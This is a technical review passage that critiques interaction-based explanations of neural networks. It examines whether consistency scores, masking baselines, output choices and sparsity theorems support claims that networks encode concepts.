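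He and colleagues applied the test throughout training and tracked the number of interactions and how well they generalised on average. They used these measurements to identify the three phases of training described in the previous section. In the first phase, the network loses many interactions that fail the test and gains a few that pass. The larger interactions it adds in the second phase pass less often, and very few of the interactions it adds in the third phase are simple ones that generalise.

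The researchers describe the learning of interactions that don't generalise as the direct cause of the gap between training and test loss. That is a strong claim for this evidence, because a network's output is the sum of its interactions, so anything that makes the output worse on new data must appear among them. The phases show which interactions are growing when the gap opens, but something else may cause both their growth and the gap.

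The test also assumes, as He and colleagues state, that the baseline network captures the real patterns in the test data. Test sets are usually smaller than training sets (CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images), so the baseline network may miss a real pattern or overfit. It may also divide an effect differently among redundant variables, as networks B and C do. In these cases, a sound interaction fails the test.

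A misleading interaction can pass the test if the training and test data share a flaw. If most flamingo photographs in both sets have water behind the bird, both networks may learn a positive interaction between patches of water. Passing would then show that the interaction carries over to similar data, but not that it has much to do with flamingos.

We can compare the original network's pass rate with the agreement between two baseline networks trained on the same test data from different starting parameters. If only 60% of one baseline's interactions passed when tested against the other, a 55% pass rate for the original network would be close to the best we could expect.

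In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used a looser version of the test, which only requires an interaction to be salient in both networks. More than 70% of the total effect of single variables carried over to the baseline network, but only 32.75% of the effect of interactions among six variables did. Overall, 42.7% of the positive effect and 31.6% of the negative effect carried over. Most of the total interaction effect was therefore specific to one of the two networks, which is hard to reconcile with a broad claim of convergence. Requiring matching signs could only lower the percentages that carried over.

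*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the stricter rule to pruning, which deletes some of a network's parameters. It counts an interaction as preserved if it is salient with the same sign before and after pruning. In ResNet-56 and VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10, light pruning mainly removed interactions among four or more variables and hardly changed accuracy. Accuracy fell substantially once pruning began to remove interactions among fewer variables.

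This result suggests that the interactions most likely to carry over are also the ones that matter most for accuracy, but it doesn't show agreement between separate training runs, because a pruned network is a copy of the original with parts removed. The larger interactions that pruning removed had little combined effect on the output, partly because about half were positive and half were negative, so they mostly cancelled out.

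### When the method looks for agreement

The comparisons so far treat each network's interactions as fixed, but researchers have some choice in how they extract them. When they use both AND and OR interactions, they first split every masked output into two parts, v(T) = v_and(T) + v_or(T), and explain each part separately. Many splits reproduce the output exactly, because a rule like the earlier film-review one can be written either as one OR interaction or as several AND interactions.

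The usual method chooses the split with the smallest total absolute effect, to keep the explanation short. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, showed that this method can give different interactions for the same network. They ran it twice on BERT, a language model, with different starting values for the split, and compared the 100 strongest interactions of each type. The two runs shared 10.9% of the AND interactions and 16.2% of the OR interactions for the smaller version of BERT, and 17.8% and 20.9% for the larger version. Two networks could therefore appear to disagree only because the extraction differed.

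Their solution is to extract interactions from several networks at once. For each set S, they take the largest absolute effect in any of the networks, and they choose the splits that minimise the sum of these maximums. Once one network has a strong interaction for S, the others can have one of up to the same strength without increasing this sum. A second term, with a weight α between 0 and 1, penalises the absolute effects in all the networks, which discourages redundant interactions.

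Suppose there are two ways to describe a pair of networks. In the first, one network has an effect of 2 for S and the other has an effect of 2 for another set, T. In the second, both have an effect of 2 for S. With α = 0.5, the penalty is (2 + 2) + 0.5 × 4 = 6 for the first description and 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 for the second, so the method selects the shared interaction. It would do the same if the effects for S were 2 and −2, because the penalty depends only on absolute values.

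For one film-review sentence, the smaller and larger BERT shared 25 of the 50 strongest interactions under the joint method, compared with 16 under the older method. Chen and colleagues also found more sharing with the joint method between LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and between two image networks with different architectures. In all three comparisons, small interactions were more likely to be shared than large ones.

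Some of this agreement comes from the method itself, which rewards it. The method is also based on the assumption that well-trained networks have similar splits, so it gives the networks a common split and limits how far each one can depart from it. When Chen and colleagues raised α from 0 to 1, which weakens the relative reward for sharing, agreement fell even though the networks were the same.

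The method can't create all of the agreement, because the interactions must still reproduce each network's own masked outputs to within a small error. If two networks respond very differently to masking, no choice of split can make their interactions identical. Researchers could find out how much agreement the method creates by applying it to a normally trained network and one trained on random labels. They could also fix the common split using two networks and test it on a third. The signs of the shared interactions would be a fairer test of agreement than their number, because the method doesn't reward matching signs.

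### Similar accuracy, different confusing samples

Evidence on "confusing samples", for which a network relies on large interactions that mostly cancel, suggests that separately trained networks do not converge. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues plotted each sample's average interaction size in one ResNet against that in another. Most points lay away from the diagonal, even when the two networks differed only in their starting parameters.

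To find the reason, the researchers changed one part of the set-up at a time. They defined the low layers as the first nine convolutional layers in ResNet-56 and the first transformer block in BERT-Tiny. They controlled these layers by copying them from other networks they had already trained.

| What differed | What stayed the same | Confusing samples |
|---|---|---|
| Low layers | Architecture, initial high layers, training data | Very different |
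| Training data | Architecture, low layers, initial high layers | More similar |
| Initial high layers | Architecture, low layers, training data | Similar |
| Architecture above the low layers | Low layers, training data | Similar |

They ran the first three comparisons on both kinds of network, and the last on ResNet-56 and ResNet-32. In another experiment, they gave pairs of networks the same first 11, 3, 1 or 0 layers and trained the remaining layers on two separate sets of 1,000 pictures. Sharing only the first layer was enough to give the two networks similar confusing samples.

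The copied layers came from trained networks, so they passed on what those networks had learned as well as their random starting point. This makes it harder to attribute the result to randomness alone, as the paper does. The experiment also measures interaction size, not direction, so two networks could have different confusing samples and still give every shared interaction the same sign.

The result is consistent with a high γ for the strongest interactions. Networks may share a core of strong interactions among a few inputs and differ in the interactions among many inputs that each network adds for particular samples. The result also matters for the test by He and colleagues, because the pass rate may depend on whether the baseline network starts with the same first layer as the original. If it does, some of the agreement could come from that layer rather than from the test data.

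### Evidence from another method

These studies all come from Quanshi Zhang's group or its collaborators and use the same family of interactions. *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides an outside comparison. Its method divides each input's range into bins and approximates the network as a sum of effects from single inputs and pairs of inputs. Each pair has a table with one joint effect for every combination of bins, and the pair's interaction strength is the root mean square of the table's entries.

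To test agreement, they trained two fully connected networks of different sizes on the same data, ranked the feature pairs by strength in one, and compared the ranking with the other network's. The score is based on the top five pairs, and a perfect ranking scores 1. It was 0.998 on synthetic data, 0.956 on measurements of aircraft-wing noise and 0.993 on a robot-arm task. On features taken from an image network and a language model, it was only 0.717 and 0.753, respectively, and most of the Shapley-based methods in the comparison scored higher.

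Even a random ranking scores well above zero on this scale. The wing data, for example, have five inputs and therefore ten pairs. If the strengths of those pairs were 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, a random ranking would score about 0.65 on average. The results for tabular data are well above that, which supports the view that separately trained networks agree on which pairs interact most.

Interaction strengths can't show whether the networks agree on direction, because squaring the table entries removes their signs. For example, x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂ have the same strength. The tables keep the signs, so correlating the two networks' tables for each feature pair would test whether the directions agree. A correlation near 1 would mean that the pair has the same pattern of effects in both networks, and a correlation near −1 would mean that the pattern is reversed.

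## What can change the scores without any change in the network?

Two networks' interactions can seem to differ only because researchers extracted them in different ways. A single network's consistency scores also depend on choices such as which output to analyse, how many contexts to sample and what to put in place of a masked variable. Some of these choices can move a pair ratio from 0 to 1.

### The choice of output

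Ren and colleagues calculated D(m) from the log-probability of the correct category, log p. Li and Zhang calculated β from its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Log-probability and log-odds both rise whenever p rises, but the interactions calculated from them can be very different.

Logistic regression shows this clearly. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and treats the total as the log-odds. Suppose every weight is 1, the bias is 0, and each input is 1 when visible and 0 when masked. The log-odds then equal the number of visible inputs:

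| Visible inputs | Log-odds | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.313 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.127 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.049 |

In log-odds, a pair's effect is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 in the empty context and 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0 with one more variable present. Every effect is zero, so the pair ratio is 0/0. In log-probability, the same two effects are

−0.127 + 0.313 + 0.313 − 0.693 = −0.194

−0.049 + 0.127 + 0.127 − 0.313 = −0.108

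A log-probability can't rise above 0, so each additional input adds less than the one before. The effect shrinks as the context grows but never changes sign. For any non-zero weights, it is always negative when the pair's weights have the same sign and positive when they have opposite signs. Every pair ratio is therefore 1, and a model that only adds up its inputs gets a perfect D(m) at every context size.

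Li and Zhang mention the probability p itself as another possible output. It gives a third answer, because p has increasing returns when it is low and diminishing returns when it is high. Take four inputs with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, and a bias of −1. The table shows the effect of inputs 1 and 2 in their two contexts of size one:

| Output | Next to input 3 | Next to input 4 | Pair ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
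| Log-odds | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |
| Log-probability | −0.194 | −0.194 | 1 |
| Probability | −0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |

β has the same problem. In the first example, the AND interaction of two inputs is −0.194 in log-probability, about half the size of a single input's effect (0.380). It easily passes a 5% threshold, and it is negative in every sample with the same input values, so its β is 1. Using log-odds prevents this when there are only two categories. With three or more, even a linear classifier has interactions in its log-odds, because 1 − p combines the probabilities of several other categories. Li and Zhang's choice therefore doesn't fully protect their results for wifi locations and ShapeNet objects.

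The logarithm's curvature may also affect the comparison between standard and adversarially trained networks. If one kind is less confident about heavily masked photographs, its outputs lie on a different part of the curve, and its D(m) could differ for that reason alone. Researchers could check this by also calculating D(m) from the category's raw score, before the network converts scores into probabilities. A linear classifier has no interactions in that score, however many categories there are. Neither paper reports its consistency score for a second choice of output.

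### Scores expected by chance

If a pair's effects have random signs, the expected ratio is still above 0. The ratio uses an absolute value, so chance differences between the positive and negative totals don't average out. Similarly, in 100 coin tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 8. With 100 contexts, the number that Ren and colleagues sampled, effects of equal magnitude and random sign give an expected ratio of about 0.08.

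For normally distributed effects with a mean of zero, the expected ratio is about 0.10. The numerator is still about 0.08 standard deviations, but the average absolute effect in the denominator is only 0.80 standard deviations. The chance level is higher still if a few contexts dominate, reaching about 0.25 if only ten of the 100 contexts have a noticeable effect and those effects are all the same size.

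Two networks can therefore have different chance levels even with the same number of contexts. Subtracting a constant from every score wouldn't fix this, because the bias nearly disappears once the signs are moderately consistent. For example, if all effects have equal magnitude, a pair with a true ratio of 0.2 averages about 0.2 when estimated from 100 contexts.

A better remedy is a shuffled-sign baseline. Researchers would keep the measured magnitudes for each pair, assign the signs at random many times, and average the resulting ratios. This needs no further runs of the network. Ren and colleagues do not report this baseline.

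Shuffling signs can't correct for similarity between the contexts, though. When 26 of the other 254 squares are visible, a given square is either visible in both of two random contexts or hidden in both about 82% of the time. When 127 are visible, this happens only half the time. A network that responds smoothly to its input would probably have more consistent effects in small and large contexts than in medium ones, even before training. Scoring an untrained network with the same architecture would show how much of the D(m) curve comes from this. Cheng and colleagues examined networks with random parameters, but measured the strength of interactions of each size, not their consistency.

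For β, the chance level depends on k, the number of samples in which an interaction is salient. If k = 1, the only effect has the majority sign by definition. If k = 2, the signs match half the time (β = 1) and differ half the time (β = 0.5), for an average of 0.75. The table gives the average for random signs:

| Samples in which the interaction is salient | Expected β |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.75 |
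| 4 or 5 | 0.6875 |
| 20 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.54 |

Li and Zhang's weighting by frequency reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because even frequent interactions have a chance level above 0.5 and rare ones still have some weight. Suppose a network has ten interactions that are salient in all 20 bird photographs and 60 that are salient in only two. With random signs, the plain average of β would be about 0.73, and the weighted average would be

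(200 × 0.588 + 120 × 0.75)/320 ≈ 0.65

Li and Zhang's averages were usually above 0.8, so random signs probably don't explain them. But the averages are closer to the chance level than to 0.5, the lowest possible score. Li and Zhang gave a random baseline for γ but not for β, and their experiments with noisy labels and inputs don't show how far β would fall if the signs were random.

### What replaces a masked variable

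Masked photographs don't look like anything in an ordinary training set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, reproduces an example in which researchers hid parts of a picture of a flatworm. It reports that a ResNet-50 gave the picture a wrong label, such as "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whichever parts were hidden, while a small vision transformer kept its original prediction or gave another reasonable one.

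*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that convolutional networks often respond to the pattern of masks instead of the visible parts of the picture. This made explanations from LIME, which removes regions to estimate their importance, indistinguishable from random ones. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a similar bias in medical images, where masking unimportant regions pushed predictions towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible.

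This matters for D(m) because Ren and colleagues measured it only in convolutional networks. The difference they found between standard and adversarially trained networks was also clearest in small contexts, where they masked most of the image. There, a pair of squares could have a consistent effect whatever the squares show, because revealing them breaks up a grid of masks.

Even without unusual inputs, the baseline value can decide the sign of an interaction. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, give the example

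v = w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4

With baselines of 2 and 3, masking either variable makes the product zero, so only the pair has an effect, which is w. With baselines of 1 and 1, the pair's effect is 6w, and the two variables have solo effects of −4w and −3w. With baselines of 4 and 3, the pair's effect is −w, even though the function and the sample are the same in all three cases.

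Moving a baseline can therefore change β, which depends on which side of the baseline each sample's values lie on. It can also change the disentanglement score. For example, let v = x₁x₂x₃, with a fourth input that has no effect, and let every input equal 1. If all the baselines are 0, the joint effect of inputs 1 and 2 is 1 in the context of input 3 and 0 in the context of input 4, which gives a ratio of 1. If the baseline of input 3 is −1 instead, the effects are 1 and −1, and the ratio is 0.

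Ren, Zhou and colleagues also compared ways of masking 20 handwritten digits and 20 CIFAR-10 photographs. They masked random squares, added up the absolute values of the AND interactions in the masked image, subtracted the total for white noise, and divided by the total for the original image. A low ratio means masking removed existing interactions without creating many new ones.

| Replacement for masked squares | Digits | Photographs |
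|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average over the dataset | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values predicted from the visible squares | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline values | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Zero did worst for digits, and the average did worst for photographs. Li and Zhang used zero for their digits and the average for their photographs, although their networks and photographs were different.

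The learned baseline values come from a method that adjusts them to weaken interactions among few variables. It found the correct value for more than 98% of the variables in 100 artificial functions with known baselines, but no one knows the correct values for photographs. The method also assumes that the simplest explanation is the right one, so it influences which interactions remain to be scored.

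Research on Shapley values gives little reason to expect a single correct choice. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that different ways of applying the Shapley value to a model give very different results, and that some give credit to variables the model never uses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a model that predicts mortality without using body mass index. When missing variables were filled in from the visible ones, body mass index still received high importance because it is correlated with variables the model does use, such as arm circumference. The same approach could produce nonzero interaction scores for a variable that a network ignores.

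*OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends reporting the baseline with every explanation, because explanations with different baselines measure different things. It compared a baseline of zero with each sample's own average in networks that model physical systems. The two did about equally well on a test of faithfulness, but for one sample they produced very different maps of which regions mattered. A faithfulness test may therefore not be enough to choose between baselines.

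Ren and colleagues made only one masking check, using zeros in place of averages, and they applied it to the effects of attacks, not to D(m). The switch to zeros may also have changed little, because the two masks are nearly identical if a network's inputs are centred so that the average pixel is zero, as is common for photographs. A stronger test would calculate D(m) and β with clearly different masks, such as a blurred image and a flat colour, but neither paper reports one.

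### Fitting the AND and OR parts

A network's AND interactions are unique once the output and baselines are fixed, but this is no longer true when researchers extract OR interactions too. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, divide each masked output into

v_and(T) = v(T)/2 + p(T) and v_or(T) = v(T)/2 − p(T)

The term p(T) cancels when we add the two parts, so it can be any number. With ten variables, we have 1,024 such numbers to choose, and the method selects those that minimize the total absolute effect.

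For a small example, suppose the output is 0 with both words masked, −1 with only the first visible, 2 with only the second visible, and 0 with both visible. All four rows below reproduce these outputs:

| First word alone | Second word alone | AND interaction | OR interaction | Total absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
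| −3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The AND interaction is negative in the first row and positive in the last. The method would reject the last row because its total is higher, but its criterion does not distinguish between the first three. The pair can therefore appear as a negative AND interaction, a positive OR interaction or a mixture of both, depending on where the search starts. If the search selects different rows for similar samples, β can change even though the network processes the samples in the same way.

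The method often also allows a small error in each output, which shortens the explanation further. Li and Zhang suggest a limit of 5% of |v(N) − v(∅)|, the difference between the outputs for the unmasked and fully masked samples. If that difference is 10, each output can change by up to 0.5. In an explanation that uses only AND interactions, an interaction among four variables combines 16 outputs, so it could change by up to 8, which could easily reverse its sign. Cheng and colleagues use a limit of 2% of the average difference, which would still allow a change of up to 3.2 in this example.

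None of this affects D(m), which uses the outputs directly. For β, researchers could report the score for AND interactions without fitting, or repeat the fit from several starting points and count how many signs change. Chen and colleagues repeated the fit on BERT but compared which interactions were strongest, not whether their signs agreed.

### Thresholds, patches and averages

The salience threshold determines which effects are included in β. Suppose an interaction has effects of 0.6, 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3 in four samples, and the largest effect in each sample is 5. With a threshold of 5%, all four effects are included and β is 0.5. With a threshold of 10%, only the two positive effects are included and β is 1. The higher threshold also raises the chance level from 0.6875 to 0.75, because fewer effects remain.

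Li and Zhang varied the threshold in other experiments but don't report how β changes with it. To cover 60% to 80% of the salient interactions in a category's samples, they needed a list of 30 to 100 interactions at a threshold of 10%, and 40 to 150 at 5%. Cheng and colleagues set their threshold from the average output over many samples instead of the largest effect in each, so even the same percentage would select different interactions in the two studies. Plotting β and its chance level against the threshold would make such results easier to compare.

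**Patch size.** Grouping pixels into larger patches can hide a reversal. In the earlier function x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₂x₃, the third input reverses the effect of the first two. If we merge inputs 2 and 3 into one patch, they are always visible or masked together, and the function becomes −1 times the product of input 1 and the patch. The effect is then negative in every context, so the ratio is 1 wherever it is defined. Smaller patches could reveal reversals that a 16 × 16 grid misses.

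Li and Zhang tested a different grouping on photographs of faces, replacing the parts they had marked by hand with regions an algorithm found from the pixels. Each output still depended on few interactions, and some, such as one between the two eyes, appeared in several photographs. Li and Zhang didn't recalculate β for the new regions. Ren and colleagues report D(m) for only one grid, so its sensitivity to patch size is unknown.

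Because D(m) gives weak pairs the same weight as strong ones, weak pairs alone can make two networks look different. Suppose 20 of 200 sampled pairs are strong, with a ratio of 0.9, and the other 180 are so weak that their signs are almost random, with a ratio of 0.1. The score is

(20 × 0.9 + 180 × 0.1)/200 = 0.18

If a second network differs only in that its weak pairs have a ratio of 0.3, its score is 0.36, twice the first network's, even though the strong pairs are the same. The same kind of effect could contribute to the difference between standard and adversarially trained networks, because many random pairs of squares in a photograph are far apart and may interact only weakly.

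Adding up the numerators and denominators separately before dividing, as in the earlier two-pair example, reduces this problem. If the strong pairs' effects are on average 100 times as large as the weak pairs', the score is 0.83 for the first network and 0.85 for the second. Ren and colleagues don't report this version, although it needs only the two averages they already had to calculate for each pair.

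## Does a high consistency score show that a network encodes a concept?

Before Li and Zhang introduced β, papers from their group had already called strong AND interactions symbolic concepts, mainly because the interactions add up to the network's output. Li and Zhang thought this claim needed more support, because an effect I(S) could be just a mathematical transformation of the output rather than something the network has learned. They therefore list four properties that real concepts should have, and a consistent direction is only one of them.

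### Li and Zhang's four tests

Li and Zhang argue that if a network relies on concepts, a few of them should be enough to explain its output for any one sample. The same few should also appear in other samples of the category and in other networks trained for the task, and each should usually push the output in the same direction across the category's samples. Li and Zhang expect the number to be small partly because of Occam's razor and partly because of the idea that people reason with a few explicit concepts instead of many vague features. They don't present these four tests as a proof, and add that a theoretical proof may not exist.

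Their networks had about 20 to 80 salient interactions per sample, at the threshold of 5% of the strongest effect. Later counts are similar. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 22 for each handwritten digit and 46 for each CIFAR-10 photograph. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported averages between 10.2 and 79.1 for a range of networks, including language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ten variables have 1,024 possible AND interactions and as many OR interactions, so these counts are small fractions of the total. The result is less impressive for the wifi table, which has only seven columns, because 20 salient interactions would be about a sixth of its 128 possible sets.

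The strongest interactions also reproduce the network's behaviour well. Using only the top 100 for each sample, Zhang and colleagues predicted the network's outputs for all masked versions of the sample with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. A sample with ten variables has 1,024 masked versions, so they predicted about ten outputs for every interaction they used.

Zhang and colleagues analysed ten words or phrases per prompt, regardless of model size, and found that the number of salient interactions stayed about the same as the language models grew. They take this as a sign that sparsity is an intrinsic principle of what networks learn, but the result doesn't show how many interactions a model has among all the words of a long prompt.

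To test whether samples share interactions, Li and Zhang built what they call a concept dictionary. They counted how often each set was salient in a category, listed the k most frequent sets, and calculated what share of a sample's salient interactions were on the list, on average. If a motorbike sample has 40 salient interactions and 28 are listed, its share is 0.7. Lists of 30 to 100 sets usually covered more than 60% to 80% of a sample's salient interactions. In the 2026 study, a list of 100 covered 83.0% for faces with eyeglasses and 68.7% for motorbikes.

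These percentages are hard to judge without a baseline. Nine face parts form 511 non-empty sets, of which 129 contain three parts or fewer. If each of 50 faces had 40 salient interactions drawn at random from those 129, the 100 most frequent would still cover about 84% of all the salient interactions, or about 53% if AND and OR interactions were listed separately. The measured coverage would have to exceed that of random sets with the same mix of sizes to show that samples share more than a preference for small sets.

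Coverage fell when Li and Zhang trained networks on random labels or noisy inputs, so it depends on what a network can learn from its data. However, part of the drop could come from interaction size. Networks trained on wrong labels tend to have interactions that involve more input variables, and there are more possible interactions of that size, so different samples are less likely to share the same ones.

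The networks also scored fairly well on the remaining tests, with β̄ usually above 0.8 and γ, the overlap between networks, from 0.5 to 0.95. The argument that networks encode concepts depends on all four results together, so a high consistency score is only part of the evidence.

### Why sparse interactions are common

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tried to explain why so few interactions are strong. Their theorem uses the average output at each level of masking. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all sets S of exactly m visible variables. The theorem has three conditions:

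1. No interaction among more than M variables has any effect, for some M smaller than n.
2. ū(m) never falls as m grows, so on average the network becomes more confident as it receives more of the input.
3. For some positive p and every m′ ≤ m, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ ū(m).

The last condition limits how much confidence the network can lose through masking. With p = 1.5, showing the network half of a sample's variables must, on average, raise its output at least 35% as much as showing it the complete sample.

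Under these conditions, Ren, Gao and colleagues prove that A(k), the sum of all AND interactions of size k, grows no faster than about n to the power p + δ, where δ is a correction that they also bound. The next step is simple counting. Let η(k) be the share of the total absolute effect that remains after positive and negative effects cancel. The absolute effects of size k then add up to |A(k)|/|η(k)|, and if each salient one is at least τ, their number can't exceed

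|A(k)| / (τ |η(k)|)

For example, suppose the effects add up to 6, which is half the sum of their absolute values, and the salience threshold τ is 0.2. The absolute values then add up to 12, so at most 12 / 0.2 = 60 effects can be salient.

The limit is most useful for larger sets. If p + δ is 1.5, doubling the number of variables from 10 to 20 multiplies the growth term by 2.8, while the number of possible sets of three grows 9.5-fold. The limit isn't useful for single variables, since n¹·⁵ is already more than n, the number of variables. It also becomes weak when nearly all the effects cancel.

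Ren, Gao and colleagues checked the conditions on 1,000 sentences from a question-answering dataset, using ten words from each. They estimated p at around 0.9 to 1.5. The table gives the share of sentences that met the second condition, the average number of salient interactions and the limit from the theorem:

| Language model | Sentences meeting the second condition | Salient interactions | Theoretical limit |
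|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.87% | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.52% | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.46% | 30.1 | 184.2 |

The limits are about six to seven times the actual numbers of salient interactions but well below the 1,024 possible for ten words. Because M was 9, the first condition ruled out only the interaction among all ten words. Sentences that broke the second condition had more salient interactions, between 43 and 80 on average, but these were still sparse. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for sparsity.

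This theorem covers only AND interactions. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that nobody had proved sparsity for AND and OR interactions used together. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave a bound for the combination. They kept the condition that ū(m) rises with m and added a smoothness condition, which limits how abruptly the rise can speed up or slow down. They calculated the bound for many simulated sequences of average outputs, so it describes what is typical under these conditions.

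None of this concerns direction or establishes that samples share interactions. Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that sharing follows from sparsity, because a network that used different interactions for every sample would need a very large number of them. But the theorem allows a large total, so each photograph could have its own 50 salient interactions and still meet every condition. Experiments are needed to determine whether samples share interactions.

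### Three meanings of "encodes a concept"

Even perfect results on all four tests would leave it unclear what "encodes a concept" means. It can mean that the network behaves in a regular way. For example, showing "green" and "hand" together pushes the output towards "beginner", and hiding either word removes the push. It can mean that the network has an internal state, such as a pattern of activity, that carries the information that both words are present and causes the push. Or it can mean that the network has something a person would recognise, such as the idea of a beginner.

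A network can meet one of these standards and fail the others. It might respond very consistently to a combination of patches that no person could name. It might also have an internal state for a recognisable idea but never use it for the output in question.

The papers mostly use "concept" in the behavioural sense, and sometimes define it that way. Zhou and colleagues define an "interactive concept" as an interaction whose absolute effect exceeds a threshold. By that definition, one strong interaction is enough to show that a network encodes a concept, without a consistency score. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues argue that interactions can be treated as the knowledge a network encodes because they are sparse and exactly match the network's outputs on masked inputs, though they admit that no definition of knowledge is widely accepted. Ren, Gao and colleagues set cognitive questions aside and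 ask only whether a small set of patterns can account for the outputs.

A technical definition of "concept" is fine, but it doesn't support conclusions about the word's other two meanings. A reader who hears that a network has learned the concept of a face will probably assume that it contains some kind of face detector and that the detector responds to faces.

### A decomposition that every function has

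The oldest argument for interactions is that they account for the output exactly. In their 2021 paper on sparse concepts, Ren and colleagues also proved that AND interactions are the only quantities that do so when each term applies to a sample if and only if all its variables are visible. Both properties hold for any list of 2ⁿ numbers, even one generated by rolling dice, so they are not discoveries about networks.

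The uniqueness also depends on the choice of AND terms. An explanation can use OR terms instead, or parity terms, which change sign whenever another of their variables becomes visible. Each vocabulary can describe every function exactly, but the number of terms differs greatly. For a function of ten inputs, counting any constant as one term:

| The output is 1 when | AND terms | OR terms | Parity terms |
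|---|---|---|---|
| All ten inputs are visible | 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| At least one input is visible | 1,023 | 1 | 1,024 |
| An odd number of inputs is visible | 1,023 | 1,023 | 2 |

Whether a network seems to use one pattern or many can depend on the types of interaction used to describe it. Ren, Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem for OR rules. In their example, a network recognises the sky if any of many patches is blue, and expressing that rule with AND interactions takes a large number of terms. They suggest treating the sky as a single concept and removing it before counting the rest. That is sensible, but it counts as one concept because people have a concept of the sky, and the paper had set such considerations aside.

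Li and Zhang give the best reply to the whole objection: the mathematics guarantees a decomposition, but not a short one. If the 1,024 masked outputs for ten variables were independent, normally distributed random numbers, roughly two thirds of the AND interactions would pass the 5% threshold, far more than in trained networks. The experiments with random labels and noisy inputs also support this reply.

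When the method extracts both AND and OR interactions, some of the sparsity comes from the method itself, because it searches for the sparsest split between the two, as Zhang, Cheng and colleagues explain. With ten variables, the method has 2,048 effects to choose and only 1,024 outputs to match, so it can always set at least half of the effects to zero. That leaves up to 1,024 effects, compared with the 10 to 79 that Zhang and colleagues counted as salient in 2026, so this search is unlikely to be the main reason for the sparsity.

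So the reply is right that interactions are more than arithmetic. Trained networks respond to masking in a much more orderly way than an arbitrary function would, and a few interactions can summarise the response. It is harder to tell whether this order has much to do with concepts.

### High scores without much of a concept

A linear model can pass all four tests. It has only solo effects, one for each variable, so it is sparse. The same variables matter in every sample, and separately trained linear models will usually agree on the important ones. If a category's samples lie on the same side of the baseline, the signs agree as well. Yet Li and Zhang count a network that has collapsed to something close to a linear regression as one that failed to learn concepts, so their tests don't exclude a case they regard as a failure.

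An existing measure, κ, can exclude networks whose inputs only act separately, because it is the share of the total strength that comes from sets of several variables. But adding a minimum κ to the tests wouldn't be enough to show that a network encodes a concept. For example, a network could count the visible inputs and square the result. With ten inputs, it has ten solo effects of 1 and 45 pairwise effects of 2. These 55 salient interactions are well within the range of 20 to 80, and pairs account for 90% of their strength. Every effect is positive, so β is 1, and so is D(m) wherever the ratio is defined. If every visible input equals 1 and every masked input equals 0, all samples share the same 55 interactions, as does any other network that computes this function.

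This network satisfies the sparsity theorem, with M = 2 and p = 2, even though it can't distinguish one input from another. On the behavioural meaning, a defender of interactions can fairly reply that every pair of inputs has a joint effect and the scores measure it correctly. It would still be odd to credit the network with 45 pairwise concepts when it follows one rule that doesn't depend on which inputs are visible.

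A sparsity requirement would rule out the logistic regression that gets a perfect D(m) from log-probabilities only in some cases. With ten weights of 1 and a bias of 0, about three quarters of the model's 1,024 AND interactions pass the salience threshold, so the requirement would reject it. This is a good argument for using several tests together. But if only three weights are 1 and the other seven are 0, just seven interactions remain, all of them salient. About 37% of their strength is joint, even though the model only adds three inputs and converts the total into a probability. These joint effects disappear when the output is log-odds.

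These functions show that a high score, even with sparsity and sharing, is compatible with behaviour that most people wouldn't call conceptual. They don't show that the interactions in a motorbike classifier also fail to encode concepts. Li and Zhang's point-cloud networks distinguish between parts, and the interaction effects differ from one combination of parts to another.

### Low scores from a clean rule

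A network can also learn a rule perfectly and still get a low score. For example, D(1) is 0 for the parity of three inputs when there is also one irrelevant input, although the rule is simple to state. Ren, Gao and colleagues discuss parity as a case where interactions aren't sparse, but they argue that it isn't a typical classification task because it offers no patterns on which to base a classification.

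That may be a reasonable limit for photographs, where few categories depend on whether the number of visible patches is odd, but it is less convincing for language. Suppose a film review contains the phrase "not well made", and the joint effect of "well" and "made" on the score for a positive review is 1 when "not" is masked and −1 when it is visible. At a context size where half of the contexts contain "not", the pair ratio is 0. A network that ignored "not" could have an effect of 1 in every context and a perfect ratio, but it would score the review incorrectly.

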